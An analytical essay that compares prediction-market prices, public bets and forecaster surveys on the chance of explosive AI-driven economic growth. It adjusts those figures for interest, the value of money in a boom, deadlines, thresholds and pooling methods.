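A price of 3 percent on Manifold means only "very unlikely", and could as easily stand for one in ten thousand as for one in thirty. In April 2025, 14 traders put the chance of growth above 10,000 percent in a single year at 3 percent before 2027, 8 percent before 2030 and 22 percent before 2050. Growth of 30 percent before 2027 had the same 3 percent price, probably because nobody thought either price worth correcting. A trader certain that neither boom would happen had to put up 97 mana to gain 3, and wait until 2027 to collect.

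Some related markets are even thinner. *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* stood at 26 percent in August 2025, with seven traders. Trading was due to close at the end of 2025, although the question can't resolve until the figures for 2030 come out. Unless its creator extended the trading period, nobody has been able to trade on AI developments in 2026.

### Real-money contracts stop at ordinary growth

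Kalshi, the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States, sells contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 14 cents looks like a 14 percent chance. The brokerage Robinhood offers contracts from Kalshi and three other exchanges, including a series on U.S. output growth in individual calendar years. The highest bracket in Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2030* is "6.1% or above".

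A contract on that bracket would pay the same dollar for growth of 30 percent as for the 8.7 percent growth of 1950. Its price can therefore set a ceiling on the chance of explosive growth in 2030, but it doesn't separate the chance of a boom caused by AI from the chance of an unusually good ordinary year. The contracts also compare each year with the year before, so a rebound from a deep slump would count.

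The longest-dated contract is Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2036*. Its listing, like the one for *US real GDP growth in 2034*, shows only the five most expensive brackets. The table gives their December 2026 prices in cents, and an upper limit for any other bracket. Robinhood doesn't report the number of traders.

| U.S. growth in the year | 2034 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 percent or below | 16 | 6 |
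| 0.6 to 1.0 percent | 13 | at most 6 |
| 1.1 to 1.5 percent | 10 | 12 |
| 1.6 to 2.0 percent | at most 10 | 20 |
| 2.1 to 2.5 percent | 13 | 12 |
| 2.6 to 3.0 percent | 16 | 14 |

If the 2036 contract has the same top bracket as the one for 2030, a bet on growth above 6 percent in 2036 costs at most 6 cents. There is reason to doubt that this is strong evidence against a boom, because other prices in the table are hard to justify. They imply that a shrinking economy is almost three times as likely in 2034 as in 2036, which nobody can know in 2026. They also make growth of 1.6 to 2.0 percent the most likely result in 2036 but one of the less likely results in 2034, when the brackets on either side cost as much or more, and there is no good reason for that difference. Prices like these probably reflect a handful of orders. The 2036 prices were also the same in August and December 2026, which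 suggests that hardly anyone was trading.

Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, has brackets for U.S. growth in 2026, and the highest is "greater than 2.5%", according to Orrery's *Will US GDP growth in 2026 be greater than 2.5%?*. Growth in an average year since 1950 would fall in that bracket. In June 2026 it stood at 42.5 percent, with a trading volume of only about $4,000, according to Accrue's *Will US GDP growth in 2026 be less than 0.5%?*. So neither series offers a contract on growth of 15 or 30 percent, and anyone who wants to bet real money on such growth has to find another person to bet against.

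### The cost of waiting

Even if an exchange did list a year of 30 percent growth by 2043, its price could be a long way from what traders believe. Suppose a trader gives the event a 3 percent chance. "Yes" costs 10 cents and "no" costs 90. She thinks "no" is a bargain, because on average it will pay her 97 cents. But she has to wait 16 years for the money, so her expected return per year is

$$\left(\frac{0.97}{0.90}\right)^{1/16} - 1 \approx 0.005$$

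or about 0.5 percent. If she can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, the most she should pay for "no" is

$$\frac{0.97}{1.04^{16}} \approx 0.52$$

"Yes" could then stand at 48 cents, sixteen times her own probability, and she would still have no reason to bet against it.

She would buy "yes" only if it cost less than 1.6 cents, and at every price in between she stays out. For a trader with any other belief, the range of prices at which they stay out is also 47 cents wide, but it starts and ends at different prices. If Manifold's 45 percent were a real-money price, somebody completely certain that growth would not explode by 2043 could buy "no" at 55 cents and earn about 3.8 percent a year, which is less than the 4 percent they could earn without betting.

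The cost of waiting also explains why such contracts would attract little trade. On an exchange, a buyer of "yes" and a buyer of "no" together put up the dollar that one of them will collect. Write d for the present value of a dollar due in 16 years, which is 0.53 at 4 percent interest. If the buyer of "yes" believes the chance is q₁ and the buyer of "no" believes it is q₂, they can agree on a price only if

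$$d\,q_1 + d\,(1 - q_2) \ge 1, \quad\text{so}\quad q_1 - q_2 \ge \frac{1}{d} - 1 \approx 0.87$$

Their probabilities have to differ by at least 87 percentage points. A sceptic at 3 percent could trade only with somebody who put the chance of explosive growth at 90 percent or more. (This assumes that both wait the full 16 years. An early boom would pay the buyer of "yes" sooner, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.)

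Traders can also sell before the market resolves. Someone who buys "no" at 90 cents and sells it at 95 two years later earns 2.7 percent a year, or more if the price rises faster. But that trader is betting on what other traders will think in two years, which does little to keep the price close to the probability of a boom in 2043.

Delayed payment lowers market prices, even on contracts that don't run for decades. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, studied contracts whose outcome was already close to certain but which had not yet paid out. Doubt about the outcome can hardly explain a discount on such contracts, so the discount mostly reflects the wait for payment. They found that it varied with the time left until payment and changed over time, so a reader can't apply a single correction to every price.

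### When the exchange pays interest

To address this problem, several exchanges now pay interest on open positions. Kalshi started at 4.05 percent a year and now pays 3.50 percent. Polymarket pays 4 percent on selected markets, which it says is "to keep long-term pricing accurate". Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that gives access to several exchanges, pays 3.13 percent.

This makes a large difference. If the position itself earns 3.5 percent and the trader could earn 4 percent elsewhere, she loses only half a point a year by waiting. The most she would pay for "no" rises to

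$$0.97 \times \left(\frac{1.035}{1.04}\right)^{16} \approx 0.90$$

so "yes" can no longer stand above about 10 cents without giving her a reason to sell it. The disagreement that two people need before they can trade shrinks from 87 percentage points to about 8.

The answer depends heavily on what else she could do with the money. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, from Economist Writing Every Day, welcomes Kalshi's interest payments but points out that a random basket of stocks earns about 7 percent a year on average, while traders in a prediction market can gain only at each other's expense. The table shows the effect on the trader who thinks the probability is 3 percent.

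| Return available elsewhere | Interest on the position | Most she pays for "no" | "Yes" can stand as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | none | 52 cents | 48 cents |
| 4 percent | 3.5 percent | 90 cents | 10 cents |
| 7 percent | none | 33 cents | 67 cents |
| 7 percent | 3.5 percent | 57 cents | 43 cents |

Stocks are riskier than a bet she expects to win 97 times in 100, so the 7 percent rows overstate the problem for a cautious person. But all three companies can change their rates at any time, so nobody can count on 3.5 percent until 2043.

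On Manifold, the cost of waiting depends on how much mana a trader could win on other questions in the meantime, not on bank interest. Good traders can grow a small balance quickly on questions that resolve within weeks. For a trader who expects to gain 20 percent a year that way, "no" on a 16-year question is worth only about 5 percent of what it will pay. Manifold has at times reduced this cost by lending users part of the mana in their open positions. If it lent them all of it, they would lose nothing by waiting.

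Manifold's trading system also puts sceptics at a disadvantage. An automated market maker takes the other side of each trade, so the price stays where the last trader left it. A new market may open as high as 50 percent, and to bring it down to 3 percent, sceptics have to tie up mana for decades for a small gain. This is a good reason to suspect that 45 percent is higher than most users' own estimates.

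Prices can overstate the probability of unlikely events even when a market closes soon. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) analysed more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices are informative and become more accurate as closing approaches. It also found a favourite–longshot bias, in which cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply. A contract on explosive growth would be cheap and many years from closing, so it would be among those that Kalshi's traders price least accurately. If the bias holds for growth contracts, even the few cents that traders pay for the top bracket probably overstate its probability.

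### What a dollar is worth in a boom

So far the sums treat a dollar as equally useful whatever happens to the economy. But a bet on explosive growth pays out in a world that is getting rich very fast, where the winner may have little need of the money. Let m be the value of an extra dollar to a trader in a boom, relative to its value without one. If she believes that the chance of a boom is q, and delay costs her nothing, a fair price to her is

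$$p = \frac{q\,m}{q\,m + (1 - q)}$$

Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich. On that assumption, a trader who gives explosive growth a 30 percent chance would pay about 25 cents for a "yes" contract that pays $1 in the first year of the boom, when she is 30 percent richer. She would pay only about 4 cents if the contract paid out late in the boom, when she is ten times richer than she would otherwise be. A market full of traders like her would therefore price the later contract as if explosive growth had a 4 percent chance, although they all believed the chance was 30 percent.

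The effect can also push prices above traders' probabilities. Someone who expects AI to take her job and halve her income might value a dollar in a boom twice as much as a dollar without one. With the same 30 percent belief, she would pay up to 46 cents for "yes", because it would insure her against the lost income. Which kind of trader sets the price depends on how widely people expect to share in the gains. Manifold's prices should be largely free of this distortion, because its play money, mana, buys almost nothing with or without a boom.

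### The public bets

People have mostly bet on explosive growth through private agreements that they then publish. If one side stakes *a* on a boom and the other stakes *b* against it, the implied probability of a boom is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

| Boom side v sceptics | What has to happen | Deadline | Stakes | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett v Sanders | World output, or world energy use, 30 percent above its earlier peak | January 1, 2043 | $1,000 v $4,000 | 20 percent |
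| Barnett v Caplan | World output 30 percent above its earlier peak | January 1, 2043 | $500 v $2,000 | 20 percent |
| Karnofsky v Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 v $5,000 | 17 percent |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v Moll and Ho | U.S. output per person 15 percent above its earlier peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 v $240,000 | 20 percent |

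Barnett made two bets in the summer of 2023, and Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. Barnett argued that AI workers can multiply much faster than people. Caplan replied that the worst bottlenecks are political, since a building permit can take a decade, and asked how world output could more than double in a year under such conditions. His objection is to growth of 100 percent, but the bet requires only 30 percent.

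The bet with Ted Sanders also pays Barnett if the world's primary energy consumption jumps by 30 percent, so the 20 percent covers a slightly wider event than explosive growth. Energy use could jump without a jump in output if, for example, AI companies built enormous numbers of data centres that had not yet earned much.

Both bets measure the stakes in shares of an American stock index fund, at the price on a day in July 2023. Caplan wanted this because 2,000 dollars would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. Indexing to stocks solves most of the problems that distort market prices. Neither side gives up the return on stocks, because each can hold the shares until the bet ends. And if the bettors' own wealth rises in line with the stock market, the stake is the same fraction of their wealth whether or not there is a boom, so the lower value of a dollar in a rich world cancels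 out.

The Caplan bet is also off if either man dies before it ends. Ordinary deaths don't affect the implied probability, since they are about as likely with a boom as without one. But a boom that ended in catastrophe would cancel the bet, so the 20 percent refers only to explosive growth that both men live through.

**Karnofsky's bet** is on the total change in the size of the world economy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suspected that AI would change the economy dramatically but was unsure whether for better or worse. He therefore wins if the economy either quadruples or halves, according to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. The 17 percent covers both outcomes together, and the bet's terms don't divide it between them.

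The probability implied by Karnofsky's bet is a poor guide to the chance of a year of 30 percent growth. World output would quadruple in 20 years if it grew by 7.2 percent every year, without a single explosive year. One year of 30 percent growth, with 3 percent in the other 19, would raise output only 2.3-fold, short of the fourfold rise Karnofsky needs to win. With 3 percent growth in the other years, he needs about four years at 30 percent, so a boom of that size would have to begin by 2041.

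The terms are generous to Karnofsky because he wins if it is merely "plausible" that output passed either threshold, and output means what the economy actually produced, whatever the official figures show. Goods that AI systems made in space for their own purposes would count. But he also takes a risk, because Caplan is the judge. Caplan acknowledges this and promises to try to deserve the trust. The loser pays within three months of a clear result, in dollars adjusted for consumer prices.

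**The August 2026 bet** is by far the largest. The two sides agreed on it in two days on the social network X, as three bets at four to one. MacAskill staked 10,000 dollars against Moll's 40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked 25,000 against 100,000 from Andrew Ho, who could lose 200,000 dollars or win 50,000. Nobody has put money in escrow, and the terms describe the bet as "an honor commitment backed by reputation". This avoids the cost of locking up money for seven years, but the winners have to trust that the losers will be able and willing to pay.

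The stakes rise only with consumer prices, so unlike Barnett's stakes, they lose value relative to the bettors' incomes in a boom. If MacAskill wins, though, Moll's 40,000 dollars go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might find the money more useful during a boom than a newly rich individual would. A boom also settles the bet at once, while the sceptics can't collect before early 2034.

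### A bet that only one side could collect

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed a growth bet that shows where this method fails. Both took very powerful AI seriously but disagreed about what would come before it. Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did that world output would double in any four-year period before AI ended the world. Christiano offered to put a 25 percent chance on four consecutive years of real growth above 10 percent before 2045. The growth would count only if both men found the accounting plausible and felt that automation was behind the growth, which would exclude recovery from a pandemic.

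Four such years could raise output by as little as 46 percent, which is less than a doubling, without growth near 30 percent in any year. The 25 percent is also only Christiano's own offer, and he said he would give higher odds with a later deadline.

Yudkowsky could collect before 2045 only once the end of the world looked so close that there was no time left for four years of growth. Christiano conceded that paying out just before the end was unsatisfying. People who expect AI to kill everyone therefore have little reason to make public bets or trade on Manifold's markets, so the odds from both leave out some of the most extreme views about AI.

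### What the odds reveal about the bettors

Someone who stakes 1 dollar to win 4 expects to profit only if the chance of winning is above 20 percent, and the person on the other side only if it is below 20 percent. So if the bettors care only about the money, and a dollar is worth the same to them in either outcome, MacAskill's probability is at least 20 percent and Moll's is at most 20 percent. The odds set only these limits, so MacAskill's probability could be 25 or 90 percent, and Moll's could be 15 percent or practically zero.

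The 20 percent isn't a compromise between the bettors' views either. Suppose one person gives an event a 50 percent chance and another gives it 2 percent. Any odds between even money and 49 to 1 would look profitable to both, so the implied probability could be anywhere from 2 to 50 percent. It depends on who makes the first offer, how hard each of them bargains and which ratios are easy to remember. Three of the four bets in the table use four to one, although one concerns American growth of 15 percent within about seven years and the other two concern world growth of 30 percent within almost twenty. These events are unlikely to be equally probable, so the bettors probably chose four to one because it was convenient.

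The size of a stake is better evidence of a bettor's beliefs than the odds are. If Ho believed that the chance of a boom was 15 percent, he would expect to gain 12,500 dollars on average, but with a 15 percent risk of losing 200,000. Few people would accept that. At 5 percent the expected gain is 37,500 dollars, which makes the bet much more attractive. So Ho's probability is probably well below 20 percent, unless he is so rich that the sum hardly matters to him. Barnett's 500 dollars against Caplan are much weaker evidence, because a person might risk that much for publicity or the enjoyment of a public argument.

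The value of money in a boom shifts both limits in the same direction. If the bettors expected to be twice as rich after a boom, each dollar that changed hands then would matter half as much to them. The dividing line for a four-to-one bet indexed to consumer prices would move to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.33$$

In that case MacAskill's side would need to put the probability at 33 percent or more, and Moll and Ho could put it as high as 33 percent and still be happy with the bet, because they would be paying with money they no longer needed. The shift is small if the boom has only just begun. This bet settles as soon as output per person has risen by 15 percent, and the break-even probability for somebody 15 percent richer would be about 22 percent.

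People who comment on a bet add a little information. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* that neither side was bluffing and that he would side with Moll. If he meant that he would accept Moll's terms, he puts the chance of such growth by the end of 2033 below about 20 percent. But he has no money on it, and neither do most people with an opinion about explosive growth. Bettors are a self-selected group of people who are confident, are willing to argue in public and have found an opponent who disagrees. Their odds can rule out some beliefs for the people who signed, but they don't show the average view of economists or AI researchers.

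## Put the forecasts on one scale

The XPT's superforecasters put the probability of explosive growth at 2.75 percent, Metaculus users at 15 percent and Manifold's traders at 45 percent, but for different thresholds and deadlines. To compare these forecasts, a reader has to convert them to the same event, adjusting for one difference at a time. Adjusting for deadlines is fairly easy, but adjusting for thresholds takes so much guesswork that the result is best given as a range.

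### Deadlines

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate h stays constant, the chance of getting through T years without the event is e^(−hT). A forecast of probability p over T years therefore implies

$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

For small probabilities, the formula gives almost the same result as dividing p by the number of years. For large ones it gives a higher figure, because each year's chance applies only if no boom has come before. Manifold's 45 percent over 17.5 years becomes 3.4 percent a year, compared with 2.6 percent from simple division. The years run from the date of the forecast.

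| Forecast | Years covered | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters: 2.75 percent by 2100 | 78 | 0.04 percent |
| XPT experts: 19 percent by 2100 | 78 | 0.27 percent |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: even odds by 2100 | 77 | 0.9 percent |
| Metaculus, late 2025, 43 forecasters: 15 percent by 2043 | 17.2 | 0.9 percent |
| Manifold, about July 2025, 30 traders: 45 percent by 2043 | 17.5 | 3.4 percent |
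| August 2026 bet: 20 percent by the end of 2033 | 7.4 | 3.0 percent |

A forecast of even odds this century implies the same yearly rate as one of 15 percent by 2043, though it sounds far more bullish. The XPT's experts gave a slightly higher probability than Metaculus users, but over a longer period. Per year, the Metaculus figure is three and a half times as high, and it is for growth of 30 percent, while the experts' is for 15 percent. Manifold's 45 percent is 16 times the superforecasters' 2.75 percent, but its yearly rate is about 95 times theirs.

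### When the hazard is not constant

With a constant hazard, a boom is as likely to start in 2027 as in 2097, if none has started before. Hardly anyone believes this, because most people who expect explosive growth expect AI to cause it. They see little chance of a boom until AGI exists, and perhaps little for another three or four years, which is how long after AGI Metaculus users expect a boom to start.

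The superforecasters' own views on AGI offer a better way to spread their 2.75 percent over the century. Hadshar reports their median probabilities that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed the existence of AGI: 1 percent by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100. If the chance of explosive growth builds up in the same proportions, the part that falls by 2050 is

$$2.75 \times \frac{20.5}{74.8} \approx 0.75 \text{ percent}$$

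The figure for 2043 in the table below also assumes that the yearly chance of AGI is constant between 2030 and 2050.

| Growth above 15 percent by | Constant hazard | Hazard that follows AGI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 0.29 percent | 0.04 percent |
| Start of 2043 | 0.72 percent | 0.49 percent |
| End of 2050 | 1.0 percent | 0.75 percent |
| End of 2100 | 2.75 percent | 2.75 percent |

On this reading, the hazard is about 0.004 percent a year until 2030, 0.036 percent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.041 percent after 2050. Assuming a constant hazard overstates the chance of a boom by 2030 about eightfold, but overstates the chance by 2050 by only a third. A four-year delay between AGI and the boom would further lower the chance of a boom by 2043, to about 0.35 percent.

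The XPT's experts expected AGI earlier, with a median probability of 45.5 percent by 2050, so the same method shifts their probability of explosive growth toward earlier years. The result is 7.0 percent by 2043, compared with 5.3 percent at a constant rate.

Extending a short forecast to a later date is riskier than shortening a long one. The 20 percent in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* becomes 39 percent by the start of 2043 if the hazard is constant, and 67 percent if the hazard starts at zero and rises in a straight line. The bet's terms are compatible with either path.

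Sources with several deadlines show whether their forecasters expect the hazard to rise or fall. Manifold's mid-2025 prices, of 3 percent before 2027, 25 percent before 2035 and 45 percent before 2043, imply a hazard that rises from 2.0 percent a year to 3.2 and then 3.9, though the 3 percent price is too crude to make the starting rate reliable. Forecasts by 114 Metaculus users of when the first year of 30 percent growth will come imply a falling hazard. In October 2025, their quartiles gave 2.8 percent a year until the end of 2035, 2.1 percent from then until 2055, and 1.0 percent from 2055 to 2123.

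A falling hazard is reasonable for someone who is unsure which theory of growth is right. Suppose you give even odds to two theories, one in which a boom has a 10 percent hazard every year and one in which it never comes. Your overall hazard starts at 5 percent. After 20 years without a boom, the first theory looks much less likely, and your hazard has dropped to about 1.2 percent, even though the hazard is constant within each theory.

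### Thresholds

To convert between thresholds, one again has to assume a shape for the tail. Karger and colleagues give two points on the tail of the economists' pooled forecast for U.S. growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress. The economists put a 10 percent chance on growth above 8.43 percent a year and a 5.0 percent chance on growth above 10 percent. The probability therefore halves over 1.57 percentage points of growth. If it goes on halving at that pace, the chance of growth above x percent is

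$$P(\text{growth} > x) = 5.0 \times 2^{-(x-10)/1.57} \text{ percent}$$

The Metaculus forecasts of the century's fastest year have a much flatter tail. In the February 2025 reading, the probability falls from 50 to 25 percent only between 11.5 percent growth and 76 percent, a more than sixfold rise in the growth rate. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.37, so its version of the economists' tail is

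$$P(\text{growth} > x) = 5.0 \times \left(\frac{10}{x}\right)^{0.37} \text{ percent}$$

| Growth above | Steep tail | Flat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.0 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 15 percent | 0.55 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.0007 percent | 3.3 percent |

From the same starting point, the steep and flat tails give probabilities that differ by a factor of eight at 15 percent growth and by a factor of more than four thousand at 30 percent. The steep tail fits a world where AI adds a few percentage points to growth and each further point is harder to get. The flat tail fits a world where growth either stays ordinary or rises sharply, so an economy that passes 10 percent will probably pass 30 percent too.

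The flat tail is the better guide for most of these sources, because the steep one comes largely from the bell curves used to produce the survey's pooled figures. The Metaculus users stated probabilities on both sides of the range that matters here, but they were forecasting the best year of a century. With an early deadline, there may be time for growth to pass 15 percent but not 30, which would make the tail steeper.

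Another group of Metaculus users forecast growth in the fastest U.S. year before 2030, giving a 25 percent chance that it exceeds 7.3 percent and a 4.3 percent chance that it exceeds 30 percent. A power law through these forecasts makes 30 percent growth about 0.4 times as likely as 15 percent growth, compared with about 0.8 times in the century forecasts. The 0.4 is probably too low, since growth could pass 7.3 percent in a good ordinary year without any boom. Multiplying the probability of 15 percent growth by 0.4 to 0.8 therefore gives a fair range for the probability of 30 percent growth, but these multipliers reflect the beliefs of Metaculus users. A superforecaster who thinks AI will raise growth moderately might have a much smaller multiplier.

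### Regions

The United States produces about 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates, or roughly 31 trillion dollars of the 120 trillion that the IMF reported for 2025, according to Gallup's *The Coming $100 Trillion*. If the U.S. economy grows 15 percent in a year and the rest of the world 3 percent, the world grows

$$0.26 \times 15 + 0.74 \times 3 \approx 6.1 \text{ percent}$$

That would be an unprecedented peacetime boom for the U.S., but the world economy would still grow more slowly than it did in 1964. If other countries kept growing at 3 percent, the U.S. economy would have to grow by 49 percent in a year for world growth to reach 15 percent, and more than double for it to reach 30 percent.

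If the boom lasted, the American share of world output would rise slowly. After five years at these rates it would be 38 percent, and world growth would be 7.5 percent. After ten years the share would be 51 percent and world growth about 9 percent. So a boom confined to the United States could last a decade without world growth reaching either the 15 or the 30 percent threshold.

Turning a U.S. forecast into a world forecast therefore depends mostly on how fast the boom would spread. None of the sources gives a probability for that. AI software can cross borders in a day, but data centres, power stations and robots take years to build, and governments may restrict chip exports or the use of AI. If we simply assume that world growth follows U.S. growth five years later, a world boom before 2043 requires a U.S. boom before 2038. At the constant hazard implied by the August 2026 bet, the chance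 of that is 29 percent. With no delay, it would be 39 percent.

### Combining people who disagree

A group's published number also depends on how somebody combined its members' answers. Suppose five people give explosive growth a probability of 1, 2, 3, 20 and 60 percent. Their median is 3 percent and their mean is 17 percent. A third method takes the odds p/(1 − p) that each person gives, averages the logarithms of those odds, and turns the result back into a probability:

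$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \approx -2.59, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 7 \text{ percent}$$

**The median** is the hardest to distort. It doesn't change if someone types 60 instead of 6, or if an enthusiast raises a forecast from 60 to 95 percent. Karger and colleagues use medians for their main results because individual answers are noisy. But a median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees. Forecasts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent have the same median as the five above, though the people who gave them are far less worried about being unprepared for a boom.

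**The mean** is right if one of the five has the correct view and nobody can tell which. The 60 percent forecast then has a one-in-five chance of being the correct one, which alone contributes 12 percentage points to the mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts, one at 10 percent and the other at 1 percent, and favours the mean, 5.5 percent, over the 3.2 percent that comes from averaging log odds. Under the Brier rule, the mean's penalty is also never larger than the average penalty of the people in it. In the five-person example, the penalty if a boom happened would be 0.69 for the mean, 0.74 for the average member, 0.87 for the log-odds figure and 0.94 for the median. Without a boom, the mean would again do better than the average member but worse than the other two methods.

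The mean's weakness is that it depends so heavily on who is in the room. If the organisers had not invited the person at 60 percent, it would have been 6.5 percent. It can also be too timid when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Karger and colleagues cite Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting, who showed that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters produces a forecast that is not well calibrated. For example, suppose two people start at 20 percent, and each finds separate evidence that lowers the chance to 5 percent. Somebody who knew both pieces of evidence would put it at about 1 percent, but the mean stays at 5. (So does the average of log odds, which is why some forecasters push a combined forecast further towards 0 or 100 percent.)

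**Averaging log odds** treats the step from 1 to 2 percent as about as large as the step from 10 to 18 percent, because each roughly doubles the odds. This suits evidence, which multiplies odds. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) give a theoretical argument for geometric pooling, a closely related method that multiplies probabilities together and rescales them. They compare pooling with the Bayesian approach of treating other people's opinions as evidence and updating on them. In a standard setting where everyone starts from the same prior, geometric pooling can match the Bayesian answer, and under certain assumptions it is the only method that does, while averaging the probabilities can't match it except in trivial cases.

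For rare events, though, averaging log odds is too sensitive to very small forecasts. If the person at 1 percent writes 0.01 percent instead, the combined figure falls from 7 to 2.9 percent, while the mean barely changes. A single answer of zero would make the combined figure zero. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, but overestimate them when asked to think about the event. Averaging log odds will pick up a lot of that noise.

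For decisions about explosive growth, the mean is probably the best way to combine forecasts, provided the people with high forecasts deserve as much trust as the rest. Forecasters mostly draw on the same history and growth models, and they disagree largely about whether the economy has a lasting bottleneck. This is closer to a case where one of them is right than to one where each has separate evidence. The median is better for describing what a typical member of a group believes.

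The choice between mean and median matters most when the forecasts are skewed. It hardly matters for Caplan's bet. If the December 2024 forecasts on Metaculus follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, their mean is about 18 percent for a boom, close to the median of 15 percent. In the XPT, a few superforecasters with high probabilities could have put the group's mean well above its median of 2.75 percent.

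### The comparison

The best event for comparing the forecasts is world output reaching at least 30 percent above its earlier peak in some year before 2043. Several sources forecast exactly this event, so their numbers need no conversion. The table leaves out conditional forecasts, such as the 58 percent on Metaculus.

The 2025–26 survey needs the most adjustment because its figures are for average U.S. growth over five years. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the yearly chance of a boom starting is constant from 2026, and that a boom, once it starts, lasts through 2049 and spreads to the rest of the world. The steep tail gives a result of practically zero, and the flat tail gives the upper figure.

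After conversion, the forecasts still range from a few tenths of a percent to 45 percent. Differences in wording therefore explain little of the disagreement between superforecasters and the online crowds, and accounting for the deadlines widens it. Prices and bets are not adjusted for the cost of waiting or the value of money in a boom. The original figures are medians, except for the survey's pooled averages, the market price, the bets and the analysts' own estimates.

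| Source | Original number | 30 percent world growth before 2043 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | 2.75 percent for 15 percent growth by 2100 | 0.2 to 0.4 percent | Timing follows their AGI forecasts; threshold multiplier of 0.4 to 0.8 |
| XPT experts, October 2022 | 19 percent for the same event | 3 to 5 percent | Same |
| XPT AI experts, tournament and survey, 2022–23 | 5 to 25 percent for the same event | 1 to 7 percent | Same |
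| Superforecasters, 2025–26 survey | 0.4 percent for U.S. growth averaging above 10 percent in the late 2040s | 0 to 0.2 percent | Boom lasts and spreads; steep or flat tail |
| Economists, 2025–26 survey | 0.9 percent for the same event | 0 to 0.5 percent | Same |
| AI experts, 2025–26 survey | 1.4 percent for the same event | 0 to 0.8 percent | Same |
| Davidson, 2021 | 30 percent for 30 percent growth by 2100 | 9 percent | Constant hazard |
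| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Even odds of explosive growth by 2100 | 16 percent | Constant hazard |
| Metaculus on Caplan's bet, late 2025, 43 forecasters | 15 percent | 15 percent | None |
| Metaculus on the date of the first 30 percent year, October 2025, 114 forecasters | 25 percent by December 2035, 50 percent by January 2055 | 34 percent | Straight line between the two dates |
| Metaculus on a four-year doubling, October 2025, 92 forecasters | 43 percent before 2050 | 33 percent | Constant hazard; doubling as likely as a 30 percent year |
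| Manifold, about July 2025, 30 traders | 45 percent | 45 percent | None |
| Barnett v Caplan, 2023 | 20 percent | 20 percent | None |
| Barnett v Sanders, 2023 | 20 percent for a 30 percent jump in output or energy use | At most 20 percent | Jump in energy use alone also counts |
| Karnofsky v Caplan | 17 percent for output quadrupling or halving by the end of 2044 | Not converted | Odds don't separate boom from collapse |
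| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v Moll and Ho, August 2026 | 20 percent for 15 percent U.S. growth per person by the end of 2033 | 12 to 23 percent | Constant hazard; world five years behind; threshold multiplier of 0.4 to 0.8 |

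## How the forecasts have moved since 2022

The forecasts compared so far date from 2021 to 2026, so they could differ partly because opinion changed as AI improved, but the dated readings are too patchy to show much of this. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from 2040 to 2030 between October 2022 and February 2025, but the available readings of its growth questions start only in October 2024. Since then, the AGI date has moved about three years later and back again, while most forecasts of explosive growth have not changed or have moved further away. Superforecasters and Manifold have too few readings of any one question to show a trend.

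### What moved on Metaculus

The table follows the medians of nine Metaculus questions, with the number of forecasters in brackets where the site showed it.

| Forecast | First reading | Later readings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI | October 2024: 57 percent (165) | December 2024: 59 percent (166); June 2025: 58 percent (174); October 2025: 58 percent (174) |
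| First year above 130 percent of the earlier peak | October 2024: March 2051 | July 2025: October 2050; October 2025: January 2055 (114); February 2026: October 2059 (114) |
| Output doubling within four years before 2050 | December 2024: 34 percent (91) | September and October 2025: 43 percent (92) |
| Caplan wins his bet | December 2024: 85 percent (37) | November 2025: 85 percent (43) |
| Highest annual growth of the century | February 2025: 11.5 percent (46) | November 2025: 11.2 percent (51); August 2026: 11.3 percent (52) |
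| Average growth over the five years after AGI | October 2024: 9.3 percent (25) | June 2025: 9.5 percent (32); June 2026: 6.0 percent (35); July–October 2026: 7.4 percent (35) |
| World output in 2047, in 2020 dollars | January 2025: 348 trillion (52) | June 2026: 311 trillion (54) |
| Ten-year average growth passing 6 percent | June 2025: December 2052 (36) | June 2026: January 2053 (37) |
| World growth in 2030 | November 2025: 3.8 percent (36) | June 2026: 4.4 percent (36) |

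The forecast conditional on human-level AI has changed the least. It stayed within two percentage points of 57 percent between the October 2024 reading of Barnett's question and Metaculus' reading in October 2025.

The forecast date of the first year of 30 percent growth moved most. Its median was eight and a half years later in February 2026, according to a copy stored by the reference site Longterm Wiki, than in October 2024. Over roughly the same period, the chance of a four-year doubling before 2050 rose by nine percentage points on WilliamKiely's question. In October 2025 both forecasts implied about a 43 percent chance of a boom before 2050, but the chance implied by the date forecasts was falling while the other was rising. The date forecasts had implied almost 50 percent a year earlier, and they implied about 38 percent by February 2026.

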